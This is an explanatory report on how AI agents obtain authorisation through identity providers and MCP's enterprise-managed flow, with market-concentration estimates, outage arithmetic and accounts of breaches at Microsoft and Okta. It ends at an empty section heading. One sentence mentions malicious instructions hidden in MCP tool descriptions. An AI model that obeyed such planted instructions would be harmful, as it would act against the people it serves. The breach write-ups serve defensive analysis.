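# Concentration risk when a few identity providers authorise most AI agent activity

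## How an AI agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that acts through other systems. It may send email, change code, make payments or edit records, with or without a person approving each step. Those systems block unknown programs, so an agent can do only what it has permission to do. In companies, that permission increasingly comes from the identity provider, the service that already checks staff when they log in and confirms their identity to the company's other software. Microsoft Entra and Okta are two of the best-known identity providers.

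If a few identity providers come to decide what most agents may do, many organisations will depend on the same few suppliers, which regulators call concentration risk. A break-in or outage at one provider could affect all of its customers at once. The provider, or a government with power over it, could also use its position for purposes the customers did not choose. But a company that runs its agents through one point can log, limit and shut them off in one place. How much weight the risks and this advantage deserve depends mainly on which decisions the identity provider makes and which are made without it.

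### Authentication, authorisation and tokens

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant needs the bug report, which is in the company's issue tracker, an online list of faults and tasks that a different firm hosts. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, while authorisation establishes what that person or program may do, such as read issues but not delete them. A valid login establishes only identity, so a colleague in sales may have one and still not be allowed to use the tracker.

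Authenticating an agent has two parts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, explains that a service has to confirm that the software is the client it claims to be, and also has to identify the person behind it and capture what that person meant to delegate. Capturing the delegation is hard because an agent's instructions can be vague. A click on "export" in an ordinary program is a clear instruction that the program can log. But when someone forwards an email thread to an agent with a one-line request, the agent has to work out which actions the request covers. Since nobody can list those actions in advance, the permission has to limit what the agent could do if it misread its instructions.

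The assistant usually shows the tracker that it has permission by attaching an access token, a short-lived digital credential, to each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, much as a train ticket does. Each token grants a set of named permissions, called scopes, such as "read files". The common standard for obtaining tokens is OAuth, which lets one program get limited access to another on a user's behalf without the user's password. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens. Its role is separate from that of the service that holds the data, even where one firm runs both, so the issue tracker in the example consists of the tracker itself and its authorisation server.

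AI applications often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to outside tools and data. The core rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) say that a tool using OAuth must accept only tokens meant for it and must not pass them on to other services. A token for the tracker should therefore not work on the payroll system. The same rules make authorisation optional, so MCP itself does not guarantee that a given tool checks anyone's permission.

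### A stored key or a consent screen

The oldest way to give the assistant access is a stored key. The developer generates a secret in the tracker's settings and pastes it into the assistant's configuration, and the tracker accepts any request that carries it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this approach for an MCP server, the program that offers a tool to AI applications, when it runs on the developer's own machine and exchanges data with the assistant directly. In that case, the protocol's rules advise the server to take its credentials from the machine's environment settings instead of using OAuth. Stored keys are quick to use and don't depend on a third party. But they often last until somebody remembers to delete them, they commonly carry more access than the task needs, and the company may not know that they exist.

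A consent screen replaces the key with a token that the developer approves in a browser. The assistant first calls the tracker without a token. The tracker rejects the call and returns an address where the assistant can look up the tracker's authorisation server. The assistant then opens that server's consent page in the developer's browser. If the developer approves the requested access, the browser carries a one-time code back to the assistant, which exchanges it for an access token. An intercepted code is useless on its own, because the exchange also requires a secret that the assistant generated at the start. If the assistant later attempts something outside its scopes, the tracker should return an error naming the missing scope, which the assistant can then request.

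This works well for individuals who want to decide what can access their own data. When the Model Context Protocol project announced its alternative in June 2026, it listed the problems this approach causes inside a company: every employee has to approve every tool one by one, the security team has no consistent policy or central record, and people connect personal accounts to work tools. South adds that people who face thousands of requests start to click "allow" by reflex, so their approvals no longer reflect real decisions.

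The consent screen also does not involve the company's identity provider. The developer may have logged in to both the assistant and the tracker through that provider, but the two tools connect to each other directly, so the provider has no record of the connection.

### Enterprise-managed authorisation, step by step

Enterprise-managed authorisation is an MCP extension that moves the authorisation decision from each employee and each server to the company's identity provider, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). It relies on a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG (a JWT is a standard format for signed data). *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the ID-JAG in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's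 terms may still change. Parecki works at Okta and Campbell at Ping Identity, both of which sell identity services.

Before the developer does anything, the assistant needs a registration with the identity provider and a separate one with the tracker's authorisation server. That server must already accept logins from the company's identity provider, and an administrator must have recorded that the assistant may act for staff at the tracker, and with which scopes. These requirements rule out ad hoc connections. For example, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, a guide for firms that want their tools to work with a company's Claude assistant, a tool cannot register Claude on the fly, because the identity provider writes a fixed client identifier into every statement it signs and the tool must already recognise it.

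The flow begins when the developer logs in to the assistant through single sign-on, using the company account. The identity provider returns an identity assertion, a signed statement that this person has logged in to this application. The assistant keeps the assertion but cannot use it to access the tracker, because it is addressed only to the assistant. The scheme therefore needs another document.

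The assistant then requests an ID-JAG by sending the identity assertion back to the identity provider, along with the address of the tracker's authorisation server and, usually, the requested scopes. No browser window opens, so the developer may not notice.

The identity provider then checks that the assertion belongs to the application presenting it and applies the administrator's rules, which may depend on the developer's group, role or login method. It can grant the whole request, grant fewer scopes, refuse, or require a stronger login first. If it grants all or part of the request, it signs an ID-JAG and returns it. If it refuses, the assistant gets an error and has no ID-JAG to present to the tracker.

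In the exchange, the assistant presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorisation server, along with its credentials for that server. The server checks the signature against keys that the identity provider publishes, confirms that the ID-JAG names this server and this client, and checks the expiry time. It also has to work out which of its own accounts the ID-JAG refers to, which can be difficult because one identity provider may identify staff by an opaque number and another by email address. For that reason Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira and has built this flow for its own MCP server in a private beta, requires a verified identity claim in the ID-JAG.

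The tracker's authorisation server still applies its own rules, and may narrow the scopes or reject the request. Atlassian stresses that it decides what token to issue. In this flow, the identity provider can therefore block access but cannot grant it alone. However, the tracker's authorisation server does not ask the developer again, so if the identity provider signs something it should not have, the tracker's local policy is the only check left.

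Finally, the assistant attaches the new access token to its request and sends it to the tracker. The tracker validates the token and returns the bug report. Further requests work the same way, going directly from the assistant to the tracker.

Where a tracker does not support ID-JAGs, Parecki and colleagues let the assistant fall back to the ordinary consent screen. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* is stricter. A tool can require the enterprise route, and the client must then not send the user to a consent page. Whether a company has centralised its agents' permissions therefore depends partly on whether each tool requires that route.

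### Inside an ID-JAG

The ID-JAG is a short list of fields with a signature attached. Seven of those below are compulsory; `resource` and `scope` are optional.

| Field | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, whose signature the statement bears | The company's identity provider |
| `sub` | The person on whose behalf the request comes | The developer |
| `aud` | The one authorisation server that may accept it | The tracker's authorisation server |
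| `client_id` | The application that may use it | The coding assistant |
| `resource` | The service that holds the data | The tracker |
| `scope` | The permissions granted | Read issues |
| `iat`, `exp` | Time of issue and time of expiry | 09:14 and 09:19 |
| `jti` | A unique serial number | Any unused value |

The `aud` field makes an ID-JAG for the tracker fail at the company's chat system, and the `client_id` field prevents another application that got hold of it from redeeming it unless it also posed as the assistant. As a further, optional protection, the draft ties the ID-JAG to a cryptographic key that only the assistant holds.

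The whole flow uses four credentials, including the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the assistant keeps so it can fetch new short-lived ones without involving the developer. The lifetimes below come from worked examples by Parecki and colleagues, and the draft does not fix any of them.

| Credential | Who issues it | Who checks it | Lifetime in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion | Identity provider | The assistant at login, then the identity provider when the assistant requests an ID-JAG | 1 hour |
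| Refresh token | Identity provider | Identity provider | 14 days |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider | The tracker's authorisation server | From 1 to about 17 minutes |
| Access token | The tracker's authorisation server | The tracker | 24 hours |

For Claude, the tool's authorisation server sets the access token's lifetime, and the customer's identity provider sets the ID-JAG's. Anthropic gives one hour as an example of a short access token lifetime. A lifetime that short doesn't interrupt the user, because Claude uses its refresh token to get a new ID-JAG whenever it needs one, for as long as the refresh token remains valid. Anthropic tells developers to treat the refresh token as long-lived for now, and expects that identity provider administrators will be able to set its lifetime later.

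The draft discourages the tracker's authorisation server from issuing refresh tokens. When an access token expires, the assistant has to present an ID-JAG again, and if the old one has also expired, it must get another from the identity provider. This keeps the identity provider involved after it first grants permission. It also means that the access token's lifetime determines how long the assistant can keep its access after permission is withdrawn.

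In its documentation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says that revoking a permission at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. The identity provider does stop issuing new ID-JAGs at once, but the flow has no step for recalling an access token the assistant already holds. With a 24-hour token, the assistant could keep reading issues until the token expired, unless the tracker cancelled it first. The token's lifetime also determines how long agents can keep working when the identity provider is down. A company that wants fast revocation needs tools that issue short-lived tokens, but each tool sets its own token lifetime.

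### What the identity provider can record

When an application requests access to a tool, the identity provider can record the application, the tool, the person the request was for, the scopes requested and granted, and the time. It can also record refusals. The provider gets none of this information when an employee clicks through an ordinary consent screen.

The identity provider does not see what the assistant does after that. In the diagrams in both the IETF draft and MCP's documentation, calls run between the assistant and the tool, with the access token, and do not pass through the identity provider. Its log might show that at 09:14 the assistant obtained permission to read and write issues for the developer, but not whether the assistant then opened one bug report, copied the entire list or closed forty issues by mistake. The provider also does not learn from the exchange whether the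 tracker's authorisation server accepted the ID-JAG, reduced the scopes, or issued a token for an hour or a week. Renewals show only that the assistant is probably still working, roughly once per token lifetime.

The "one auditable trail across every connector" that the Model Context Protocol project promises is a record of access decisions. To find out what an agent did with its access, a company has to check each tool's own logs, which vary. There may also be a further connection that neither the trail nor the tool's logs explain well. An MCP server often has to call another platform, such as a customer database, to do its job, and South found that the way it authenticates there was not yet standard and often relied on custom code.

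An ID-JAG identifies a person and an application, but not necessarily the agent that acted. Its optional `act` field can identify whoever is acting on the person's behalf, but the draft leaves the rules for filling it to later extensions. Parecki and colleagues caution that the application's identity is no substitute for the actor's. For now, two agents running inside the same assistant for the same developer could look identical to the identity provider.

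### Agents with an identity of their own

Every ID-JAG names a person in its `sub` field, in this case the developer, and the assistant acts within that person's permissions. Microsoft calls agents that work on demand for a signed-in user "assistive agents", and those that run in the background under their own identity "autonomous agents". The latter might monitor network logs or carry out scheduled maintenance. Because an autonomous agent has no user whose login could start the chain, MCP handles it with a different extension, OAuth Client Credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself.

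Companies used to improvise by giving an AI agent either an ordinary staff account or a service principal, the account under which a program acts in Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft now recommends against both for agents. Login rules written for people work badly for an agent with a staff account, and routine reviews of staff access may remove its permissions by mistake. Service principals suit programs that do the same thing every time, but according to Microsoft they don't require a human sponsor, and their audit entries don't identify the actor as an agent.

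Its replacement, Microsoft Entra Agent ID, gives each agent an account called an agent identity. This is still a service principal, but of a special type that has no password, key or other credential of its own. The credentials are held on a template called an agent identity blueprint, which obtains tokens for every agent identity made from it. If a company runs separate sales assistants for North America, South America and start-ups, all three can share a blueprint, and an administrator can apply one rule to all of them or disable them together. But whoever controls the blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for each of its agents. An agent identity works only inside one tenant, the customer's own separate area of the cloud service, although a software vendor can publish a single blueprint to many tenants.

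When an agent works alone, the subject of its token is the agent identity. When it works for a person, the subject is the person and the agent identity appears as the actor, a distinction that the ID-JAG draft leaves open. Simons (2025), a senior manager of Microsoft's identity business, wrote in *Riding the AI Wave* that the aim was for logs to read "agent acting on behalf of Alex" and not just "Alex", and that the company was pursuing changes to OAuth to make this possible. For systems that accept only user accounts, such as some mailboxes and calendars, Microsoft also allows an agent a second account that resembles an employee's and is paired one to one with its agent identity.

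Entra also differs from the ID-JAG flow in that it issues an agent identity's access tokens itself, whereas under the IETF draft the tool's authorisation server issues the token and can refuse to do so. For those Entra tokens, the identity provider therefore both applies the policy and issues the credential that gives access to the tool. Where the tool is one of Microsoft's own, such as its email or file storage, Microsoft also runs the service that receives the calls.

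South expects some agents to switch between working for a user and working alone. The coding assistant could easily be one of them, reading issues for the developer by day and sorting new bug reports overnight with nobody logged in. Its daytime requests can use an ID-JAG, but for the overnight work it needs its own identity, permissions that don't come from any employee's role, and someone accountable for it. Microsoft's design handles the last of these with a sponsor, a named person or group the company can contact if the agent causes a security incident.

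## How concentrated agent authorisation is

No public figure shows what share of AI agents' activity Microsoft, Okta or any other identity provider authorises. A company that moves its agents to an identity provider will usually start with the one that already handles its staff logins, so staff login figures give some idea of which providers would gain from such moves. Some providers publish counts of the agents in their own products. But surveys and internet scans suggest that much agent access, perhaps most, still uses stored keys or borrowed accounts, or requires no login at all.

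### Who handles staff logins

MarketsandMarkets' *Identity and Access Management Companies* estimates that Microsoft, Ping Identity, IBM, Okta and Oracle together hold 25–30% of the global market for identity software. That market includes more than staff logins, such as the systems shops and banks use to log in their customers, so the five firms' share of staff logins could be much higher. Research firms estimate each vendor's share, but they sell the results. QKS Group's *Market Share* (2025), for example, costs $4,900.

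Microsoft probably has the largest user base. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported from the company's January earnings call that Microsoft 365, its office software, had 450 million commercial subscribers, each of whom has an Entra account. *Microsoft Entra ID*, an article by the IT services firm WWT, gives a figure of 1.2 billion Entra sign-ins a day. Some of these people first log in through Okta or Ping, which then confirms their identity to Entra, so a Microsoft account does not show that Microsoft makes the decision.

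Okta is much smaller than Microsoft but specialises in identity. Its revenue was $834 million in the quarter to the end of October (Alspach, 2026, *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*). Most of its income comes from large organisations. Okta reported in August that 5,255 customers paying at least $100,000 a year made up about 85% of its contract value. Ramp, which sells software for managing company purchasing, puts Okta's adoption rate at 57% overall and 70% among enterprises. These rates measure something different from the combined 25–30% for five firms. Ramp counts buyers, presumably among the firms in its own data, however little each one spends, and a firm that buys Okta may use Entra too.

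Overlap of this kind is easiest to see in consumer logins. *SSO-Monitor* (2023) found 1,632 popular websites that let people log in with a Google, Facebook or Apple account. Google worked on 86% of them, Facebook on 70% and Apple on 29%. These figures add up to more than 100% because most sites accepted more than one provider, so adoption rates like these cannot be used as market shares.

The evidence on Google's workforce business is older and indirect. A company that uses Google for email also gets Google accounts for its staff, so email gives a rough guide. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) cites a finding that Google ran email for 28.5% of the most popular internet domains and Microsoft for 10.8%, in data from 2017 to 2021. However, these figures count a domain with ten employees the same as one with 100,000. The only evidence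 for Ping Identity is a ranking. It advertises its ninth consecutive year as a "Leader" in the research firm Gartner's comparison of access products, which does not measure market share.

### Counting agents

The biggest agent count comes from Microsoft (2026), which announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management console, since the launch in May. The total had already reached nearly 40 million, across tens of thousands of companies, two months after the launch, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. The slowdown suggests that many of the first 40 million were existing agents that companies added in bulk.

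Registration is weak evidence that an agent is active. Office 365 IT Pros, a group of independent specialists, asked in *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) how many of the 40 million registered agents were doing useful work. Registration also doesn't show that Entra authorises an agent, because the Agent 365 inventory includes agents with no Entra identity, according to Microsoft's documentation. But agents that companies build on Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other platforms now receive an Entra Agent ID automatically once a customer connects the platform, and Microsoft expects to finish the rollout in December. An administrator can then apply Entra's access rules to those agents, although what the rules can control varies by platform.

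Okta has not published a comparable count. Its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, told Alspach that Okta for AI Agents, which gives agents managed identities, was still a "relatively small" part of the business. He said Okta had closed twice as many deals for it in the latest quarter as in all earlier quarters combined. Okta charges nothing extra for Agent SSO, which lets its identity service approve an agent's access to other applications without a consent screen, so sales figures will understate Okta's role. Thiemann, in *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security*, reported in September that Agent SSO was generally available.

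Security companies are entering the same business through acquisitions. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) lists Palo Alto Networks' $21.1 billion purchase of CyberArk, CrowdStrike's $740 million purchase of SGNL and Cisco's $400 million purchase of Astrix. Some firms that end up authorising agents may therefore be missing from today's lists of identity providers.

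Market share is hard to calculate properly, partly because companies lack the data. In ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*, Joy Chik, who ran Microsoft's identity business, said that few companies knew how many agents were active on their systems. An identity provider could count the requests it approves, but it never sees agents that use stored keys, so it cannot work out its own share.

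The operators of the tools that agents use could help measure how concentrated agent authorisation is. Each ID-JAG an issue tracker receives shows which identity provider signed it, and the tracker's logs show which requests used stored keys or tokens from a consent screen. If the operators of a few dozen widely used tools published these counts each quarter, anyone could estimate each provider's share. The counts should separate reading data from changing it or making payments, since a million searches may matter less than one bank transfer.

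### Agents that bypass the identity provider

The best evidence on the other routes comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It searched two databases of internet-connected machines for MCP servers, sent each of 28,715 candidates an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% accepted a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. So about 70% accepted requests with no step in which a company's identity provider could take part. At most 30% involved the company's provider, because the OAuth group includes servers that use the ordinary consent screen, which also leaves that provider out.

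Other samples give very different results. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers tested in July had no OAuth. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled servers from two public directories in June 2025 and found that 63 of the 76 reachable ones required a login. Much of the difference probably comes from the sampling. Sohail's sample came mostly from Smithery, a commercial host that puts a login in front of the servers it runs, while internet scans also pick up experiments left running by mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later.

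All three studies count servers without measuring how much each is used. One popular server may handle more requests than thousands of abandoned demonstrations. The scans also miss servers inside company networks, where identity providers are most likely to control access. Sohail's sample shows that logins can become concentrated without any of the familiar identity providers. Smithery runs one OAuth authorisation server for all the tools it hosts, so its customers depend on Smithery for access whichever provider handles their staff logins.

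Surveys cover what happens inside companies, but they count organisations and usually let each one give several answers. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software, 44% of organisations authenticated agents with static keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts. Another Alliance survey, reported by AgentLair (2026), found that 52% used identities meant for programs, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents work under an employee's identity. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* reports that only 32% of enterprises gave each agent its own identity with limited permissions. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* found that every organisation surveyed used long-lived credentials for agents and only 45% used any short-lived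 ones. The long-lived category includes OAuth tokens, so this finding doesn't show that every company relies on stored keys.

An agent that logs in with an employee's account may well still go through Entra or Okta, but the provider's log shows only the employee. The provider could block that agent by disabling the account, which would also lock out the employee. Only the static keys clearly bypass the provider, and the surveys don't show how many agents or requests use them.

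It is therefore unlikely that a few identity providers authorise most agent activity today. The enterprise route through MCP is only about six months old. It is more plausible that they will in future, given Okta's sales growth and Microsoft's decision to issue identities to agents on other companies' platforms.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share. If three identity providers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If N providers have equal shares, the index is 10,000 divided by N, so dividing 10,000 by any score gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce it, which is about 2.6 for a score of 3,800.

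Squaring the market shares gives the big suppliers most of the weight, so the provider with 50% of the market contributes about two-thirds of the score. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from a small constant, the index also measures how far a market is from one in which every customer has a different supplier. The paper cites US Justice Department guidelines under which a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated and one scoring below 1,000 is competitive.

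If the five firms hold the 30% that MarketsandMarkets reports, and no other firm is bigger than any of them, the index for identity software as a whole cannot exceed 900. It gets close to 900 only if one firm holds nearly all of the 30% and the rest of the market consists of tiny firms. If the five were equal, at 6% each, the index would be at most about 600. The whole market is therefore competitive by the Justice Department's standard. Staff logins and agent authorisation could each still be highly concentrated, but nobody has published the shares needed to calculate the index for either.

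A low score would not protect an individual company, which normally uses one identity provider for its staff. The index calculated for that company alone would be 10,000, the maximum, regardless of the market's score.

Market shares also don't reflect dependencies that providers have in common. If the two smaller providers in the 50%, 30% and 20% example share a cloud service and the largest uses another, the index calculated by cloud is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If all three use the same cloud, it is 10,000, although customers still see three competing brands.

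Sohail found a similar pattern among MCP servers. Of the 76 servers he could reach, 65 were on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. The index for networks was 7,360, equivalent to about 1.4 equal-sized networks. The sample inflates this figure, since 56 of the 76 servers were Smithery's and shared a single domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, then so were nine of the other 20, and the index for those 20 is 2,750, which is still highly concentrated. Twenty servers is a very small sample, but the result shows how tools from many separate operators can depend on one network.

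### Why concentration matters even if reliability stays the same

Suppose N identity providers each serve an equal share of users, and each is down with probability p at any moment, independently of the others. The expected share of users affected is N × (1/N) × p = p, regardless of the number of providers. The chance that all of them are down at once is p^N.

Suppose each provider is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. With one provider, 0.1% of users are affected on average, and the chance that everyone is affected at any given moment is one in 1,000. With ten providers of equal size that fail independently, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance that everyone is affected falls to one in 10³⁰. Small outages become more common, because at least one of the ten is down about 1% of the time, usually affecting a tenth of users.

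In both cases, any one customer's provider is down for nine hours a year. But if a tenth of freight companies lose their agents for an afternoon, the others can carry some of their loads, whereas if they all lose them together, nobody can step in. Concentration increases expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of users affected. Suppose it grows with the square of the share affected, so that an outage for everyone is 100 times as bad as an outage for a tenth. Expected harm with ten independent providers is then about a tenth of what it is with one. Individual customers don't have much reason to consider this when choosing a provider, because most of the benefit of spreading the risk goes to others.

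Real failures are not independent. A shared cloud, shared software or an attack that works on several providers can cause a correlated failure, in which many users fail at the same moment from one cause. Suppose a common cause takes down all N providers with probability c, and otherwise each provider is down independently with probability q. The chance that all are down is then c + (1 − c) × q^N. Adding providers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change c.

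In the table below, every provider is still down 0.1% of the time, and only the cause of the downtime changes.

| Arrangement | Average share of users affected | Chance that everyone is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten independent providers | 0.1% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Ten providers, a tenth of each one's downtime from a common cause | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten providers, all downtime from a common cause | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

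In the third case c is 0.0001, so everyone is affected for a little under an hour a year, and having a hundred providers instead of ten would not reduce that time. A modest amount of shared infrastructure therefore removes most of the protection that independent providers would give. A customer or regulator who wants to reduce the risk of a general outage would learn more from a list of the providers' shared infrastructure than from their market shares.

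### Whether a large provider is safer

The calculation holds p fixed, which defenders of large providers dispute. A large firm can afford specialist security staff, constant monitoring and spare capacity, so it may have fewer outages and be harder to break into than the small operators it replaces. Akiwate and colleagues report that large web providers make this claim, and that network engineers reply that centralisation can make services less available, weaken competition and threaten privacy.

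How much more reliable the large provider has to be depends on how harm grows with the number of users affected at once. If harm is proportional to that number, one large provider is preferable to ten small independent ones as soon as its downtime is lower than each of theirs. If harm grows with the square of that number, its downtime must be about ten times lower. For example, if each small provider is down nine hours a year, the large one would need to be down for less than about 50 minutes.

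There is good evidence that many small operators handle logins badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found 325 security flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could lead to account takeover. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown application sign itself up with a server, affected 96.6% of the servers. Enterprise-managed authorisation rules out that kind of sign-up. But the researchers could test only servers that allowed self-registration, and they excluded 316 behind strict company access controls, so the sample may be missing the better-run servers.

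Sohail's comparison is consistent with this. On Smithery's platform, 94.6% of servers required a login, compared with 50% elsewhere, and no Smithery server let outsiders list its tools without one. Sohail cautions that operators who choose such a platform may already be more careful. He also found that the login requirement prevented automated scanners from checking those servers for malicious instructions hidden in their tool descriptions.

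A large provider's stronger security settings protect only the customers who use them. In November Microsoft (2026) reported that 57% of organisations still relied on sign-in methods that attackers can defeat by phishing, such as codes sent by text message, even though Entra now gives new accounts a phishing-resistant passkey by default. Large providers also attract attackers, because a single break-in can open many customers' systems. Both Okta and Microsoft have had break-ins that reached customers.

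These studies show that a professional platform often beats a hobbyist or an inexperienced tool developer, but none compares the outage or breach rates of large and small identity providers. Their findings are a good argument for moving agents off stored keys and unprotected servers, but a weaker one for having only two or three providers, because ten professional firms might achieve nearly the same p.

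## How a breach at one provider reaches many customers

A breach at an identity provider can let an intruder act as its customers. The intruder might read their email, change their records or take over agents that already have permission to do these things. How far the damage spreads depends on what the intruder gets. A stolen password usually opens one account. An intruder who gets control of something all customers share, such as the keys that sign the provider's tokens, the code that checks them or the definitions of its administrator roles, could reach many customers at once. A breach at a company that stores tokens for many customers can spread in a similar way, even if the company never checks anyone's identity.

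Since 2023, intruders have taken customers' data through Microsoft, Okta and Salesloft, a sales software company. Researchers have also found two serious flaws in Microsoft Entra that, as far as anyone knows, attackers never used.

### Microsoft's signing key

When a tool receives a token, it checks the identity provider's signature. Anyone who has the secret key used to create that signature can make valid tokens for any user without needing a password or contacting the provider.

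In May 2023 hackers began forging tokens to read email that Microsoft hosts. They signed the tokens with a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts. The board links the hackers to the Chinese government.

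Two safeguards should have made that key useless against governments and companies. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, and a consumer key was never supposed to work for business email. The first safeguard failed because Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a major cloud outage that involved its manual process for doing so. It had no alert for old keys that were still active, and only Entra, its business system, replaced keys automatically. The second failed because Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys in one combined list, as customers had asked, without adequately updating the software that tells the two apart. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

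Together, the key and the faulty check gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. No defence limited it to these accounts, but Microsoft believes it held back, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The board says the key could also have given access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins, although Microsoft is confident the group used it only for email.

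The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, when its security staff saw unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June. The next day, an alert they had written also fired. It relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and took ten more days to work out that they were signing tokens with its key. After it invalidated the key in late June, the group went back to phishing, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working everywhere at once.

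Customers depended on Microsoft to learn what had happened to them. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it could not give past logs to customers who had lacked the premium licence. It told the US Commerce Department on 23 June that the theft there had begun on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so a provider's size is poor evidence of how well it protects its keys. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

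### Okta's support system

Okta's breach in autumn 2023 began in its support system, where customers upload files to help staff diagnose faults. Some of these files were recordings of browser traffic and contained session tokens, which keep a person logged in. Anyone who copies a valid token can take over the session without a password.

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) is the company's own account, written by its chief security officer. An intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. The intruder then used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five customers. The intruder got in through a service account for the support system. An Okta employee had logged in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password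 to that profile. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

Here too, customers noticed first. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, the day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. BeyondTrust, a security company, sent a similar report on 2 October. Throughout, Okta was searching its logs for records of opened support cases, but the intruder had gone straight to a page listing files, which produced a different kind of record. On 13 October BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta found the compromised account on 16 October and disabled it on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report.

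In November Okta reran the reports the intruder had downloaded, noticed that one file was larger than it should have been, and realised that its first count of affected customers was too low. According to Bradbury's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, the intruder had taken a list of everyone who used the support system. For 99.6% of them the only contact details were a name and an email address, but many were Okta administrators, so the list was useful for phishing. The breach did not affect customers in two high-security environments for US government work, or users of Okta's Auth0 product, because their support systems were separate.

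### Entra's internal tokens

In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have exposed almost every customer of Microsoft's Entra. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token to act for users when communicating with one another. An old interface to Entra's directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could have acted as any user in any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

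Such an administrator can create accounts, grant permissions and open any service that uses Entra for login. Customers could not have protected themselves, because the tokens bypassed their access rules. They would also have had little chance of noticing, because reading the directory through the old interface left no log and changes would have appeared under a real administrator's name. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants within minutes, because companies often give guest accounts to one another's staff, which link each tenant to others. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

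Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft had a fix running worldwide by 17 July and added further restrictions in August. *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft's public record of the flaw (CVE-2025-55241), gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0.

SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that neither Mollema nor Microsoft found evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Customers can search their own logs for suspicious changes using a query Mollema published, but they have to rely on Microsoft's internal records to detect an intruder who only read the directory.

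A central service has the advantage of fast repairs. Microsoft changed its own systems, and no customer had to do anything. If each customer had run its own copy of the software, each would have had to install an update, and attackers could have studied that update to break into customers who were slow to install it.

### The Agent ID Administrator role

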